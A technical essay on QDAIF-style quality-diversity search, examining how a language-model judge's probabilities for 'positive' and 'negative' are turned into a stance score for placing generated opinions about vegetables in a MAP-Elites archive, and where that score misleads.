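# Using a language-model judge's label probabilities as a continuous stance coordinate in quality-diversity search

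## Quality-diversity search and the need for a stance axis

Quality-diversity search algorithms look for many good solutions that differ from one another, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for the single best one. Early work applied them to things a program can measure, such as the speed and height of a simulated robot. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extended them to prose. Its method, QDAIF, uses one language model to write texts and a second, the judge, to score them. The judge labels each text "positive" or "negative", and the probabilities it gives to those two words yield a stance score between 0 and 1. This score determines which other texts a new text must outperform to be kept.

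One of their tasks serves as the example throughout. The program has to collect short, on-topic opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based foods, ranging from disgust to enthusiasm.

### Why optimising quality does not supply a range of opinion

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training language models for variety, gives Einstein's birthday as an example of a question that needs only one answer. Showing readers the range of opinion on whether vegetables are pleasant to eat, however, requires good texts from several positions. Researchers call this aim Overton pluralism, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as representing a range of perspectives that people actually support.

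Maximising quality does not reward a model for producing such a range. The usual training objective is the average reward over a model's answers, which rises as the model gives more probability to the highest-scoring ones. If two answers tie for the highest score, giving only one of them earns the same average as giving both. If one is even slightly better, the optimum is to give only that one. In practice, *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that training on reward alone tends to settle on a few high-reward answers and suppress others that are just as valid. When asked a hundred times to name a shade of blue, the open model Qwen3-8B produced about 18 different shades. After training that also rewarded difference, it produced 40.

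Models' opinions narrow in the same way. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) collects evidence that training on human feedback concentrates a model's probability on a few answers to survey questions. Asking again does not add much variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that more than 94% of calls returned the same option when a prompt called for an even spread over several. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and dataset give answers more varied than the human answers they should match.

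For the vegetable task, Bradley and colleagues ran a version of their search that selected for quality only. It kept a pool of the 100 highest-scoring texts and used them as examples for writing new ones. Three texts printed from early in a run have stance scores of 0.44, 0.68 and 0.97, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Three from the very end score between 0.001 and 0.004, and all of them open with some spelling of "I don't like". The quality question is only whether a text is on topic, so it doesn't favour dislike. A likelier cause is that once a few high-scoring complaints are in the pool, the model imitates them, and the imitations score well too. The same process might have moved another run towards praise.

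*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that different answers do not guarantee coverage of the positions people hold. A hundred texts in praise of vegetables can differ in vocabulary, length and choice of vegetable while taking the same position. A search meant to cover stances therefore needs a way to measure stance, and a rule that stops a strong text at one end of the scale from displacing a weaker text at the other.

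### MAP-Elites, one iteration at a time

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the MAP-Elites algorithm in full. The user chooses a fitness function, which measures the quality of a solution, and one or more features along which solutions should differ. The user then divides the range of each feature into intervals, which form a grid of cells called the archive. Each cell keeps the fittest solution found in it so far, called its elite. Mouret and Clune give the example of searching for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. A slow, heavy robot stays in the archive as long as no faster robot is found in the same cell.

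QDAIF's opinion task has a single feature, stance, and 20 cells, numbered from 0 at the negative end to 19 at the positive end. The first material is three opinions that the researchers wrote by hand. One recommends vegetables and pulses, one prefers meat and ice cream, and one professes no opinion. For the first 50 iterations the writing model produces texts from these examples to populate the archive. After that, up to iteration 2,000, every iteration takes the same course:

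1. The program picks stored texts at random from the archive and puts them into a prompt, which holds three examples.
2. A language model with 13 billion parameters reads the prompt, in which each example follows a line announcing a random opinion piece about vegetables, and continues the pattern with a new piece. The limit is 50 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. Because the model imitates what it has just read, the new text resembles its parents without copying them exactly.
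3. The judge, a separate model with 70 billion parameters, answers two questions about the new text. The first is whether someone in it is talking about liking or disliking vegetables and explaining why, "yes" or "no". This gives the fitness, from 0 to 1. The second is whether the opinion is "positive" or "negative", which gives the stance score.
4. The program finds the cell whose edges enclose the stance score.
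5. If the cell is empty, the new text moves in. If the cell has an occupant, the new text replaces it only by having higher fitness. Otherwise the program discards the newcomer.

In one run that Bradley and colleagues document, the writing model produced an opinion by a self-declared vegetarian who finds vegetables tasty, with stance 0.998 and fitness 0.905. In another run, it produced a sentence about eating vegetables because they are healthy, with the same stance and fitness 0.731. In a shared archive, both texts would have fallen in the same cell, however the stance axis was divided, and the archive would have kept the vegetarian's opinion because of its higher fitness. In a third text, meat and ice cream are "far more delicious than vegetables". Its fitness of 0.963 is higher than either, but its stance score of 0.018 places it at the other end of the archive, so it would not replace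 either of them. Ranking on quality alone would have placed it above both.

Mouret and Clune's algorithm is for problems where one cannot step directly from cell to cell, because one searches among descriptions of solutions and nobody knows which cell a description belongs to before evaluating it. Texts therefore have to be written first and assigned to cells afterwards. Searching for all the cells together also has an advantage over searching for each separately, because a good solution for one cell often begins as a variation on the elite of another. For example, a grudging opinion may turn into a warm one when the model drops a clause. Some cells may still stay empty, either because no solution belongs there or because the search never finds one.

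Researchers compare runs by their QD score, the sum of the highest fitness found in each cell, with empty cells counting as zero. With 20 cells and fitness capped at 1, the maximum score is 20. An archive with 18 cells filled at a fitness of 0.95 would score 17.1, while one holding a single perfect text would score 1. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) used the QD score for a search in which four different language models wrote competing computer programs. It reported a score of 45.90, compared with 20.46 for a single-node search with the same number of model calls.

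On the opinion task, QDAIF reached significantly higher QD scores than the baselines over five runs of each method, but it did worse with human readers. Bradley and colleagues had two people rate five texts from each method without knowing which method produced them. The simplest baseline, which samples repeatedly from a prompt containing the three hand-written opinions, received 5.0 out of 5 for quality. Default QDAIF received 3.2, and none of its variants reached the baseline. Ten ratings per method are few, but the gap may arise because fitness in this task measures only whether a text is on topic. For example, one QDAIF elite stays on topic but repeats three times that its author would rather have scrambled eggs for breakfast. The judge gave it a fitness of 0.998, and the readers gave it 2.5.

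An earlier version of the method had a similar problem. Aleph Alpha's May 2023 blog post, *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, describes a search for reviews of the film *Die Hard* in which fitness was a text's similarity to a short reference phrase. The search found texts that were nearly identical to the phrase and hardly reviews at all. A high QD score therefore means that the archive is full of texts that the scoring functions rate highly. Separate checks are needed to tell whether those texts are good and whether their stances match their stance scores.

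### Probabilities, log-odds and calibration

Stance has no physical unit, as a robot's height does, so QDAIF measures it using a language model's next-token probabilities. Given some text, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. For example, when prompted with an opinion and an instruction to label it, the judge might assign a high probability to "positive" as the next word and a low one to "negative". Programs usually work with the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. Probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.01 have log-probabilities of 0, about −0.69 and about −4.61, respectively.

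The stance score *s* is the share of the two labels' combined probability that goes to "positive". For many purposes it is easier to work with the log-odds,

$$z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The fraction is the odds. At *s* = 0.8 "positive" is four times as likely as "negative", the odds are 4, and *z* is about 1.39. Where the labels are equally likely, *z* is 0, and where "negative" is ahead, *z* is below 0. The logistic function leads back from log-odds to the stance score:

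$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

| Log-odds *z* | Odds of "positive" to "negative" | Stance score *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.99 |

The odds increase by the same factor, about 2.7, from each row to the next, but the steps in *s* shrink quickly, from 0.23 for the first step above the middle to about 0.01 for the last. The slope of the curve is *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 at the centre and less than 0.007 at *z* = 5. The negative side mirrors the positive, so *z* = −2 gives 0.12. The same change in the judge's log-odds therefore moves a text much farther along the archive's axis near the middle than near the ends.

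Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 opinions a stance score of 0.8, and careful readers then sort them into positive and negative. If the readers call 80 of them positive, the judge is well calibrated at 0.8. If they call only 60 positive, it is overconfident at that score. Calibration can vary from score to score, and Bradley and colleagues give this as a reason for spacing the edges of their cells unequally.

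MAP-Elites treats a feature value of 0.998 as a position, whatever its source, and compares a text only with the occupant of the cell at that position. Suppose the judge gives 0.998 to a lukewarm opinion. That opinion then competes with the vegetarian's enthusiastic text in cell 19. If the lukewarm text is fitter, it replaces the enthusiastic one. If it is less fit, the program discards it, even though the cell for lukewarm opinions may be empty. In either case the error is not visible in the archive, and the program goes on using the archive's elites as examples for the next texts. Because distortions in the stance score can change which texts compete, we need to know how far a number derived from two label probabilities can be trusted as a position on a scale of opinion, and what happens to the search where it cannot.

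## From two label probabilities to one number

QDAIF's judge never writes a number. The program calculates the stance score from the probabilities of the two labels.

### The judge and its prompt

Every evaluation prompt for the opinion task in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* has three parts, each under its own heading: an instruction, the input text, and a blank response. For sentiment, the judge is instructed to classify the opinion by writing "positive" or "negative". Because the prompt ends after the response heading, the next token should be one of those two words, or the beginning of one. The fitness question has a different instruction.

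A language model that has only learned to continue text might write anything after the response heading. Bradley and colleagues trained their judge, a 70-billion-parameter model from Aleph Alpha, to follow instructions. They used adapters, which are small trainable modules inside an existing network, and large public collections of tasks phrased as instructions. On SST-2, a standard test of whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, the judge's accuracy rose from 60% to 96%. The training tasks included SST-2, but not the test sentences. On ANLI, which was held out of training and tests whether one statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 34%, about the level of guessing, to 58%.

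These figures are for a 2023 judge, and even the 96% measures only part of what the search needs. Accuracy depends just on which label is more probable, so a judge that gave every favourable sentence a stance score of 0.51 would be as accurate as one that gave them all 0.99. The search would produce very different archives with the two judges.

### The calculation

Suppose the judge reads an opinion and gives "positive" a probability of 0.62 and "negative" a probability of 0.08. The remaining 0.30 is spread over all the other tokens in its vocabulary. With *p*₊ and *p*₋ for the two label probabilities, the stance score is

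$$s = \frac{p_{+}}{p_{+}+p_{-}} = \frac{0.62}{0.62+0.08} \approx 0.886.$$

The corresponding log-probabilities are −0.478 and −2.526. A program could convert them back into probabilities, but subtracting them is enough. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *p*₊ turns it into 1/(1 + *p*₋/*p*₊), and the ratio *p*₋/*p*₊ depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ln p_{+}-\ln p_{-})}}.$$

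The difference, −0.478 − (−2.526) = 2.048, is the log-odds *z*, and the logistic function turns it back into 0.886.

It doesn't matter which label goes in the numerator, provided the cell edges are symmetrical about the midpoint. Swapping the labels changes *s* into 1 − *s* and *z* into −*z*, which reverses the order of the cells without changing which texts share one. Bradley and colleagues also ran their search on short stories about a spy and a politician, with the labels "horror" and "romance". Some of their tables run from horror to romance, and others run the other way.

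The label probabilities contain information that the judge's written answer loses. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions with YES or NO. They measured how often a correct solution outranked an incorrect one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. For Qwen2.5 on a set of school-level problems, the written verdict scored 0.582, while the probability share of YES scored 0.873. The written verdict only sorts solutions into two groups, while the probabilities also rank them within each group.

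### What the published scores imply about the formula

Bradley and colleagues do not print this formula, and their wording also fits others. They call the "log probability" of the two responses their measure of diversity, and elsewhere they describe the axis as based on the judge's logits, the raw scores a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. But QDAIF's cell edges and printed scores run from 0 to 1, while log-probabilities are never above 0 and logits can be any real number.

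The wording makes sense if log-probabilities or logits are the inputs to the calculation and *s* is the output. To get from logits to log-probabilities, a model subtracts one shared constant from every logit, a fact that Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, use to work out the number format inside commercial models. The constant cancels when one label's log-probability is subtracted from the other's. If ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the two logits, then

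$$z = \ln p_{+}-\ln p_{-} = \ell_{+}-\ell_{-}.$$

A program can therefore start from either and arrive at the same stance score.

Aleph Alpha's blog post on the earlier film-review version comes closest to stating the formula. It describes a sentiment score calculated from the log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative", and it calls a similar score for a yes-or-no question a "normalized probability". The main branch of CarperAI's *OpenELM*, the library behind the experiments, contains only QDAIF's poetry task, which doesn't need label probabilities because GPT-4 picks a genre and a tone from lists. The code for opinions and stories is in a separate experimental branch. The two-label formula is therefore an inference from the published descriptions and scores, not from that code.

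The scores are strong evidence for it. Opinions in QDAIF's runs have stance scores such as 0.095, 0.119, 0.223, 0.622, 0.679, 0.731, 0.924 and 0.940. As log-odds, these are −2.25, −2, −1.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 2.5 and 2.75, all multiples of 0.25. Only 23 of the roughly 900 three-decimal numbers between 0.05 and 0.95 correspond to such multiples, so coincidence is very unlikely. The pattern would arise if the software stored the two logits as multiples of 0.25 and applied the logistic function to their difference.

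If the score were the judge's probability for "positive", the probability on other tokens would shift it away from these values. It would stay at them only if the other tokens together had less than about 0.1% for every text, in which case both formulas would give the same score.

### Probability on other words

The cancellation that makes the formula convenient also discards the total probability of the two labels, *M* = *p*₊ + *p*₋. Together, *s* and *M* determine the label probabilities, since *p*₊ = *sM* and *p*₋ = (1 − *s*)*M*, but QDAIF places a text by *s* alone.

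Two texts from Bradley and colleagues' runs, both with a stance score of 0.971, show why this could matter. One is a link to a health website, followed by a remark that it has some interesting information about vegetarian diets. The other is a statement by someone who eats no meat, dairy or fish, but a lot of fruit, vegetables and nuts. The table shows invented label probabilities that would give both texts that score.

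| Text | "positive" | "negative" | All other tokens | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about avoiding animal products | 0.961 | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.971 |
| Link to a health website | 0.0971 | 0.0029 | 0.900 | 0.971 |

With the probabilities in the second row, the judge would usually give neither label. It might instead begin a sentence or write "neutral", which the prompt does not offer. One of the hand-written examples professes no opinion, so the task includes texts without a clear label from the beginning. For such a text, *s* compares the probabilities of two labels that the judge would probably not give.

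The fitness score offers some protection, because the statement (fitness 0.953) would be kept over the link (0.076) if both fell in the same cell. But the link could still fill an empty cell and serve as an example for new texts. Fitness is also computed from two label probabilities, "yes" and "no", so a small total can go unnoticed there too. A program could store *M* next to *s* without querying the judge again, and flag texts with a low *M*.

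Solved examples in the judge's prompt should also help, because they show the expected form of answer. Bradley and colleagues tried prompts with two, four and eight example stories for the genre question. Human readers rated the resulting stories higher when the prompt had more examples, but we can't tell from this whether the total label probability rose.

### Several spellings of one label

Some of the probability outside the two labels may belong to other spellings of those labels. Language models usually treat "positive", "Positive" and "positive" with a space in front as three different tokens, each with its own probability. The end of the prompt can influence which one is most likely. A program that reads only one spelling of each label may miss most of the probability the judge assigns to that label.

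Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.31 for "positive", 0.40 for "Positive", 0.19 for "negative" and 0.02 for "Negative". The lower-case forms alone give *s* = 0.31/0.50 = 0.62. All four forms together give 0.71/0.92 ≈ 0.77. In an archive of 20 equal cells, the text would move from cell 12 to cell 15.

The remedy is to add up all the tokens that express each label before taking the share. Gulati and Wunder define their score this way. In the notation used here, with *V*₊ and *V*₋ for the two sets of tokens and *q*(*v*) for the probability of token *v*, it is

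$$s = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_{+}} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_{+}} q(v)+\sum_{v \in V_{-}} q(v)}.$$

The token set for each label needs care, because a rule that accepts every token beginning with the label can also accept other words. Gulati and Wunder found 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 that match "no" under such a rule, including "not" and "November". When they accepted only exact forms of the two verdicts instead, the measure of how well the score ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones changed by at most about 0.001 across three models and two sets of problems.

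That is more reassuring for ranking than for an archive. Gulati and Wunder use their score to choose which answers a person should review, so only the order of the scores matters. An archive has fixed cell edges, so if a different token set raised every stance score slightly without changing their order, some texts would still change cells.

### Labels of more than one token

For the stories, Bradley and colleagues also used an axis for the ending, with the labels "happy ending" and "tragedy". The first label is two words long, so computing its probability takes more than one prediction: the probability of "happy" is multiplied by the probability of "ending" given "happy". Depending on the vocabulary, "tragedy" may also be several tokens. Neither the method section nor the list of prompts gives a rule for multi-token labels.

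The choice of rule can decide on which side of the middle a story falls. Suppose "happy" has a probability of 0.40, "ending" follows it with a probability of 0.60, and "tragedy" is one token with a probability of 0.30. Three plausible rules give three scores:

| Rule | "happy ending" | "tragedy" | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Whole label | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
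| Average per token | √0.24 ≈ 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The whole-label rule gives the probability that the judge writes exactly that label, but it counts the judge's tendency to stop after "happy" as evidence for tragedy, even though "happy" alone is a clear enough answer. Reading only the first token avoids this, though it also counts any other answer that begins with "happy". Averaging the log-probabilities per token (the square root in the table) compensates for length, but the result is no longer the probability of anything the judge might write.

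Whole labels are also harder to score through commercial interfaces, many of which return probabilities only for positions in the answer the model wrote. If the judge answers "tragedy", the user can't see how likely "ending" was after "happy". Labels that are single tokens in the judge's vocabulary avoid this problem.

### The order of the labels

QDAIF's sentiment prompt always names "positive" before "negative", and the order of the options may influence the answer. If naming "positive" first adds a constant to the log-odds of every text, the ranking stays the same but all the texts shift towards the positive end. A general preference for one label word would have the same effect.

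To detect an order effect, one can run the prompt with the labels in both orders. Suppose a text has log-odds of 2 when "positive" comes first and 1 when it comes second. If the order adds a constant in one case and subtracts it in the other, averaging the two to 1.5 cancels the effect, and the stance score becomes 0.82 instead of the 0.88 from the first order alone. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) similarly presents a pair of answers to a judge in both orders and adds up the probabilities of each outcome. Running both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge, and it does not remove a preference for the word "positive" itself, because the word is the same in both prompts.

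### Averaging over a rating scale

Two labels are the smallest case of a more general method. The judge can instead choose a rating, say from 1 to 5, and the program averages the ratings, weighting each by its probability. If *P*(*r*) is the judge's probability for rating *r*, the score is

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_r r\,P(r)}{\sum_r P(r)}.$$

With only two ratings, 0 for negative and 1 for positive, this average equals the stance score *s*. For a mild opinion, the two-label prompt makes the judge divide its probability between negative and positive, while a longer scale lets it put probability on a middle rating. How closely such averages follow human ratings is a separate question.

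Leftover probability also lowers a weighted sum of ratings. Suppose the judge gives 0.2 to rating 3, 0.5 to rating 4 and 0.2 to rating 5, with 0.1 on tokens that are not ratings. The weighted sum is 3.6, and dividing by the total of 0.9 gives 4.0. Without the division, the text would lose 0.4 points only because the judge might have begun its answer with another word. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier method, G-Eval, for omitting this step. They ask the judge for a rating on a finer scale, such as one with 100 points, normalise over the ratings alone and convert the average back to the original scale.

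Their printed equation applies the exponential function to a quantity that they call a probability, but this gives the ordinary average only if the quantity is a log-probability. With actual probabilities, the example above would come out at about 3.2, close to the middle of the scale, because exponentials of numbers between 0 and 1 are all fairly similar. With two labels, exponentiating the probabilities would keep every stance score between 0.27 and 0.73. QDAIF's scores reach 0.998, so its program cannot be doing this.

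Wang and colleagues tested the method by checking whether a judge's ratings of single answers agreed with its direct comparisons of the same answers. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Part of this drop may come from how they count conflicts, because two answers with equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison picks a winner, and averages are equal less often than whole numbers are. The test also compares the judge only with itself, so it can't establish that the finer positions are correct.

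### Access to label probabilities in 2026

All these scores require a judge whose probabilities the user can read. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the probability of every token. Commercial interfaces are more restrictive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) examined OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, and found that 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log-probabilities on request.

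Support for log-probabilities is better among open-weight and older models than among the newest proprietary ones. DeepInfra, which hosts open-weight models, documents log-probabilities for up to 20 alternatives at each position. On OpenAI's forum, the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for the top 20 from GPT-4.1 nano. For the later GPT-5 series, another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page warns that the available parameters differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that neither of those models returns log-probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

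Someone using one of the newest proprietary models as a judge may therefore have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. This works fairly well in the middle of the scale but badly near the ends. At a stance score of either 0.995 or 0.999, a hundred answers would most likely all be "positive", so the count would probably not distinguish the two scores, although they are far apart in log-odds.

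Interfaces that return log-probabilities usually list only the top 20 tokens. If both labels are on the list, the difference between their log-probabilities is the same as it would be without the limit, because the listed values are normalized over the full vocabulary.

If one label is missing from the twenty listed tokens, computing the score from the other label alone gives exactly 1 or 0. This is nearly right when the listed label has most of the probability. If "positive" has 0.93 and the twentieth token has 0.0002, then "negative" has at most 0.0002, and the true score is above 0.999. But if "positive" has only 0.004 and the twentieth token has 0.003, the true score could be anything from about 0.57 upwards, while the calculation still returns 1 and places the text in the most positive cell. A program can tell these cases apart by using the twentieth token's probability as an upper bound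 on the missing label's.

If both labels are missing, the formula divides zero by zero, and Gulati and Wunder assign 0.5. That would be a poor choice for an archive, because it would place a text in the middle of the opinion scale when the judge had given neither label appreciable probability. QDAIF also has a cell boundary at exactly 0.5, so a rounding convention would decide which of the two middle cells the text goes in. Leaving such a text out of the archive would be safer.

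Missing labels were rare in Gulati and Wunder's data. When they imposed a limit of 20 tokens on their open models, both verdicts were missing for at most 7 of 4,883 solutions, and in four of the six combinations of model and problem set this never happened. But these were complete solutions with a clear question attached. A search like QDAIF also produces stray links, headlines and unfinished sentences, especially early in a run, and the labels are more likely to be missing from the list for such texts.

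## Confidence in a label and strength of a stance

Even without these defects, a stance score is the share of probability the judge assigns to "positive", but the archive treats it as the text's position on a scale from disgust to enthusiasm. This works only if the judge assigns a higher probability to "positive" when the text is more positive. Unequally spaced cell edges, like QDAIF's, don't remove the need for this assumption, because moving the edges can't correct the order when a lukewarm text scores above an enthusiastic one.

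### Correctness, reader share and intensity

Suppose the judge gives an opinion about vegetables a stance score of 0.99. The score might be the probability that "positive" is the correct label for what the author thinks. It might be the share of readers who would choose "positive" if they had to pick one of the two labels. Or it might be the intensity of the opinion, meaning how much the author likes vegetables. The table gives invented values of all three for four constructed texts.

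| Text | Probability that "positive" is correct | Readers choosing "positive" | Intensity, −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vegetables are fine. I'm happy to eat them." | 0.99 | 99% | +1 |
| "Nothing makes me happier than a plate of vegetables." | 0.99 | 99% | +5 |
| "I'd walk miles for roast peppers, but boiled cabbage is vile." | 0.60 | 60% | +4 and −4 |
| "Oh good, kale again," from someone known to loathe it | 0.02 | 70% | −4 |

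An archive of opinions needs to measure intensity. "Vegetables are fine" is a mild endorsement, but nobody could mistake it for a complaint, so a judge that estimates correctness or reader share gives it the same score as the rapturous text. The peppers and cabbage text expresses far more feeling than the mild endorsement, yet it scores much nearer the middle. Estimates of correctness and reader share differ for the kale text because most readers miss the sarcasm.

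*Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real pair of this kind. A sentence from *Das Kapital* compares capital to a vampire that lives by sucking labour, and one from the British Liberal Democrats' 2019 manifesto promises an independent review of how to set a living wage. Both are pro-worker, and a judge asked to choose between "pro-worker" and "pro-employer" could be nearly certain about each.

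Human labels can measure different quantities too, so it matters which ones a score is tested against. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) uses a set of film reviews that 20 people each rated from −4 to 4. The average of those ratings measures intensity. The paper also uses a set of online comments whose toxicity score is the share of annotators who called the comment "toxic" or "very toxic". A comment scores 1 whether all the annotators call it "toxic" or all of them call it "very toxic".

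A mixed text may have no correct label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes labelling mistakes from real differences in how people read a text, and lists sentiment and stance among the tasks where such differences arise. In these cases, a label probability could at best match the share of readers who would choose that label, and models match it imperfectly. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites evidence that the spread of models' labels only partly reproduces the pattern of human disagreement, and that how closely it does so varies between models.

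Confidence also varies with the judge. In *How to train your stochastic parrot* (Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott, 2025), two OpenAI models labeled a tweet that sarcastically congratulates the US Supreme Court on having lost the public's trust. GPT-3 gave "Negative" a probability of 77% and GPT-4 gave it 99%, although the tweet was equally hostile both times. GPT-4 may have been better at spotting sarcasm, or just more overconfident.

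### Why confidence often follows strength

There is nevertheless a good argument for the assumption. Let *x* be a text's true position, above 0 if it is favourable and below 0 if it is not. Each reader forms an impression of *x* that is off by a random amount, and chooses "positive" if the impression is above 0. If these errors follow a logistic distribution with spread σ, the share of readers who choose "positive" is

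$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/\sigma}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = \frac{x}{\sigma}.$$

If σ is the same for every text, the log-odds are proportional to the strength of the opinion. Readers agree more about the label when the opinion is stronger, so a judge that accurately estimated the share of readers who would choose each label would also rank the texts correctly by strength.

A text that is more favourable on balance can get a much lower stance score if it is also more ambiguous, because σ measures ambiguity and varies between texts. A mild but plainly worded endorsement might have *x* = 1 and σ = 0.2, which gives log-odds of 5 and a stance score of 0.993. A passionate text that makes points on both sides might have *x* = 2 and σ = 4, which gives log-odds of 0.5 and a stance score of 0.62.

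How well the assumption works therefore depends on whether clear texts also tend to be strong ones, and they often do. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model used baseball fans' comments to predict how they had rated their experience, and marked each prediction as high or medium confidence. High confidence went with explicit ratings, strongly directional sentiment or an unambiguous overall verdict. Medium confidence went with comments that were mixed, thin or contradictory. This is the pattern the assumption requires, although the model gave its confidence in words, and confidence given that way need not behave like a label probability.

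QDAIF's own scores also offer some support. Bradley and colleagues print nine texts from the run that selected for quality only. Two are off topic, and the stance scores put most of the other seven in a sensible order. A text that repeats "I hate vegetables" scores 0.001, and one that calls vegetables boring scores 0.004. A text whose author likes vegetables scores 0.963, and one whose author "really" likes them scores 0.999.

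### What a score near 0.5 can mean

A judge that can answer only "positive" or "negative" may split its probability evenly between them for several unrelated reasons. The writer may have no view, or may weigh good points against bad ones. The text may contradict itself, be about something else or make no sense. All of these texts would appear in an archive as moderate opinions.

The appendix tables for the four comparison methods contain 27 opinions, and only four have stance scores between 0.25 and 0.75. Each is there for a different reason:

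- At 0.378, the author has no opinion and remarks that some people prefer vegetarian diets and others prefer meat. This is a truly neutral text.
- At 0.438, the author doesn't think vegetarian diets are particularly healthy, but believes that people should eat more plants. The two halves pull in opposite directions.
- At 0.679, the text introduces some tips for overcoming food cravings. It takes no position on vegetables, and its fitness is 0.011.
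- At 0.269, the author cites a saying that people who don't like vegetables can't like meat, and adds, "But I do like meat." This may be meant as a counterexample, in which case the author dislikes vegetables, but it is hard to be sure.

Fitness would help filter out the text on food cravings, but it is less useful for distinguishing neutral texts from conflicted ones, because both are on topic. The neutral text has a fitness of 0.777 and the conflicted one has 0.818. The total label probability might not separate them either, since a judge can assign nearly all its probability to the two labels in both cases.

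A person with a strong opinion can also get a middle score. One fan in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* wrote that they attend only if invited or given free tickets. The model predicted a rating of 5, with medium confidence, but the fan had given a 10. The predicted rating was moderate because the comment contained too little evidence of the fan's opinion.

Researchers who place political texts on a scale usually allow for this by letting the model decline to give a position. Benoit and colleagues instructed their models to return "NA" when a party's manifesto took no position on an issue, so that they would not invent one. When a manifesto did not mention an issue, GPT-4o still tended to infer a position from the party's general ideology, while Claude and Gemini more often only reported that the issue was missing. QDAIF's judge cannot decline, so it gives every text it scores a place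 on the axis.

### Texts that share a score

Neutral texts can score far from 0.5, so a user can't catch them all by treating only the middle cells with suspicion. Four of the 27 opinions begin with the words "I do not have an opinion", and their scores are 0.029, 0.029, 0.378 and 0.881.

The score of 0.881 is reasonable, because the author tries to eat vegetables as often as possible and lacks an opinion only about *which* ones to eat. The judge evidently used more than the opening words. The neutral text's score of 0.378 is also about right. The score of 0.029 is harder to defend for the two texts that received it. One author does not think that eating vegetables is better than eating meat, which is compatible with thinking them equally good. The other is ashamed of not eating vegetables, which if anything suggests a belief that people should eat them. Given only two labels, most readers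 might still choose "negative" for both texts, but neither author expresses strong opposition to vegetables.

The shame may itself be the cause, since "ashamed" is a negative word and the judge may have responded to the mood of the sentence instead of its attitude to vegetables. The same confusion could explain a high score in the quality-only run, where a text has a stance score of 0.971 although its author is positive about a favourite book, a guide to diet and lifestyle, and not about vegetables.

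Comparing texts with identical scores makes the loss of intensity easier to see. The table includes examples from QDAIF's runs and from the comparison methods.

| Stance score | Log-odds | Texts with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.029 | −3.5 | No opinion, but vegetables are not a better alternative to meat |
| | | No firm opinion, but ashamed of not eating vegetables |
| | | Dislikes eating plants because they cause gas, though they may be healthy |
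| 0.993 | 5 | "Kids can eat vegetables if we make them fun" |
| | | Neither favours nor dislikes vegetables, then claims to love them |
| | | Plant foods changed the author's life and brought new energy |

The sentence about children is cheerful and assumes that eating vegetables is desirable. Nearly everyone asked to label it might choose "positive", so 0.993 could be an accurate estimate of the share of readers who would do so. As a measure of enthusiasm, 0.993 is far too high, because the sentence implies that vegetables are not much fun on their own. Yet it gets the same score as a text about how vegetables changed the writer's life. The text that disclaims any preference and then professes love contradicts itself, but it scores far from the middle because the judge seems to have given the second statement much more weight.

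Some texts are also in the wrong order. The text whose author likes vegetables and doesn't miss meat scores 0.963. Two texts that express little view on whether vegetables are pleasant to eat score higher: "The best vegetable is the one that tastes best to the individual" (0.989) and an observation that some people prefer cooked plant foods and others raw ones (0.982). The author who likes vegetables also doubts whether a vegetarian diet would be possible, which may have made the judge less certain. If so, that text scored lower because it contained evidence on both sides, while the blander texts contained none against "positive".

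One text that expresses strong but mixed feelings scores 0.119. Its author says twice that they like eating vegetables, then says they hate raw carrots, raw celery and soft lettuce. A reader might reasonably place this author on the positive side, as someone who is fussy about preparation. A sample of 27 texts is too small to estimate how often such errors occur, but they appear at both ends of the scale and in texts with decent fitness, so a search would not reliably remove them.

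### Evidence from political texts

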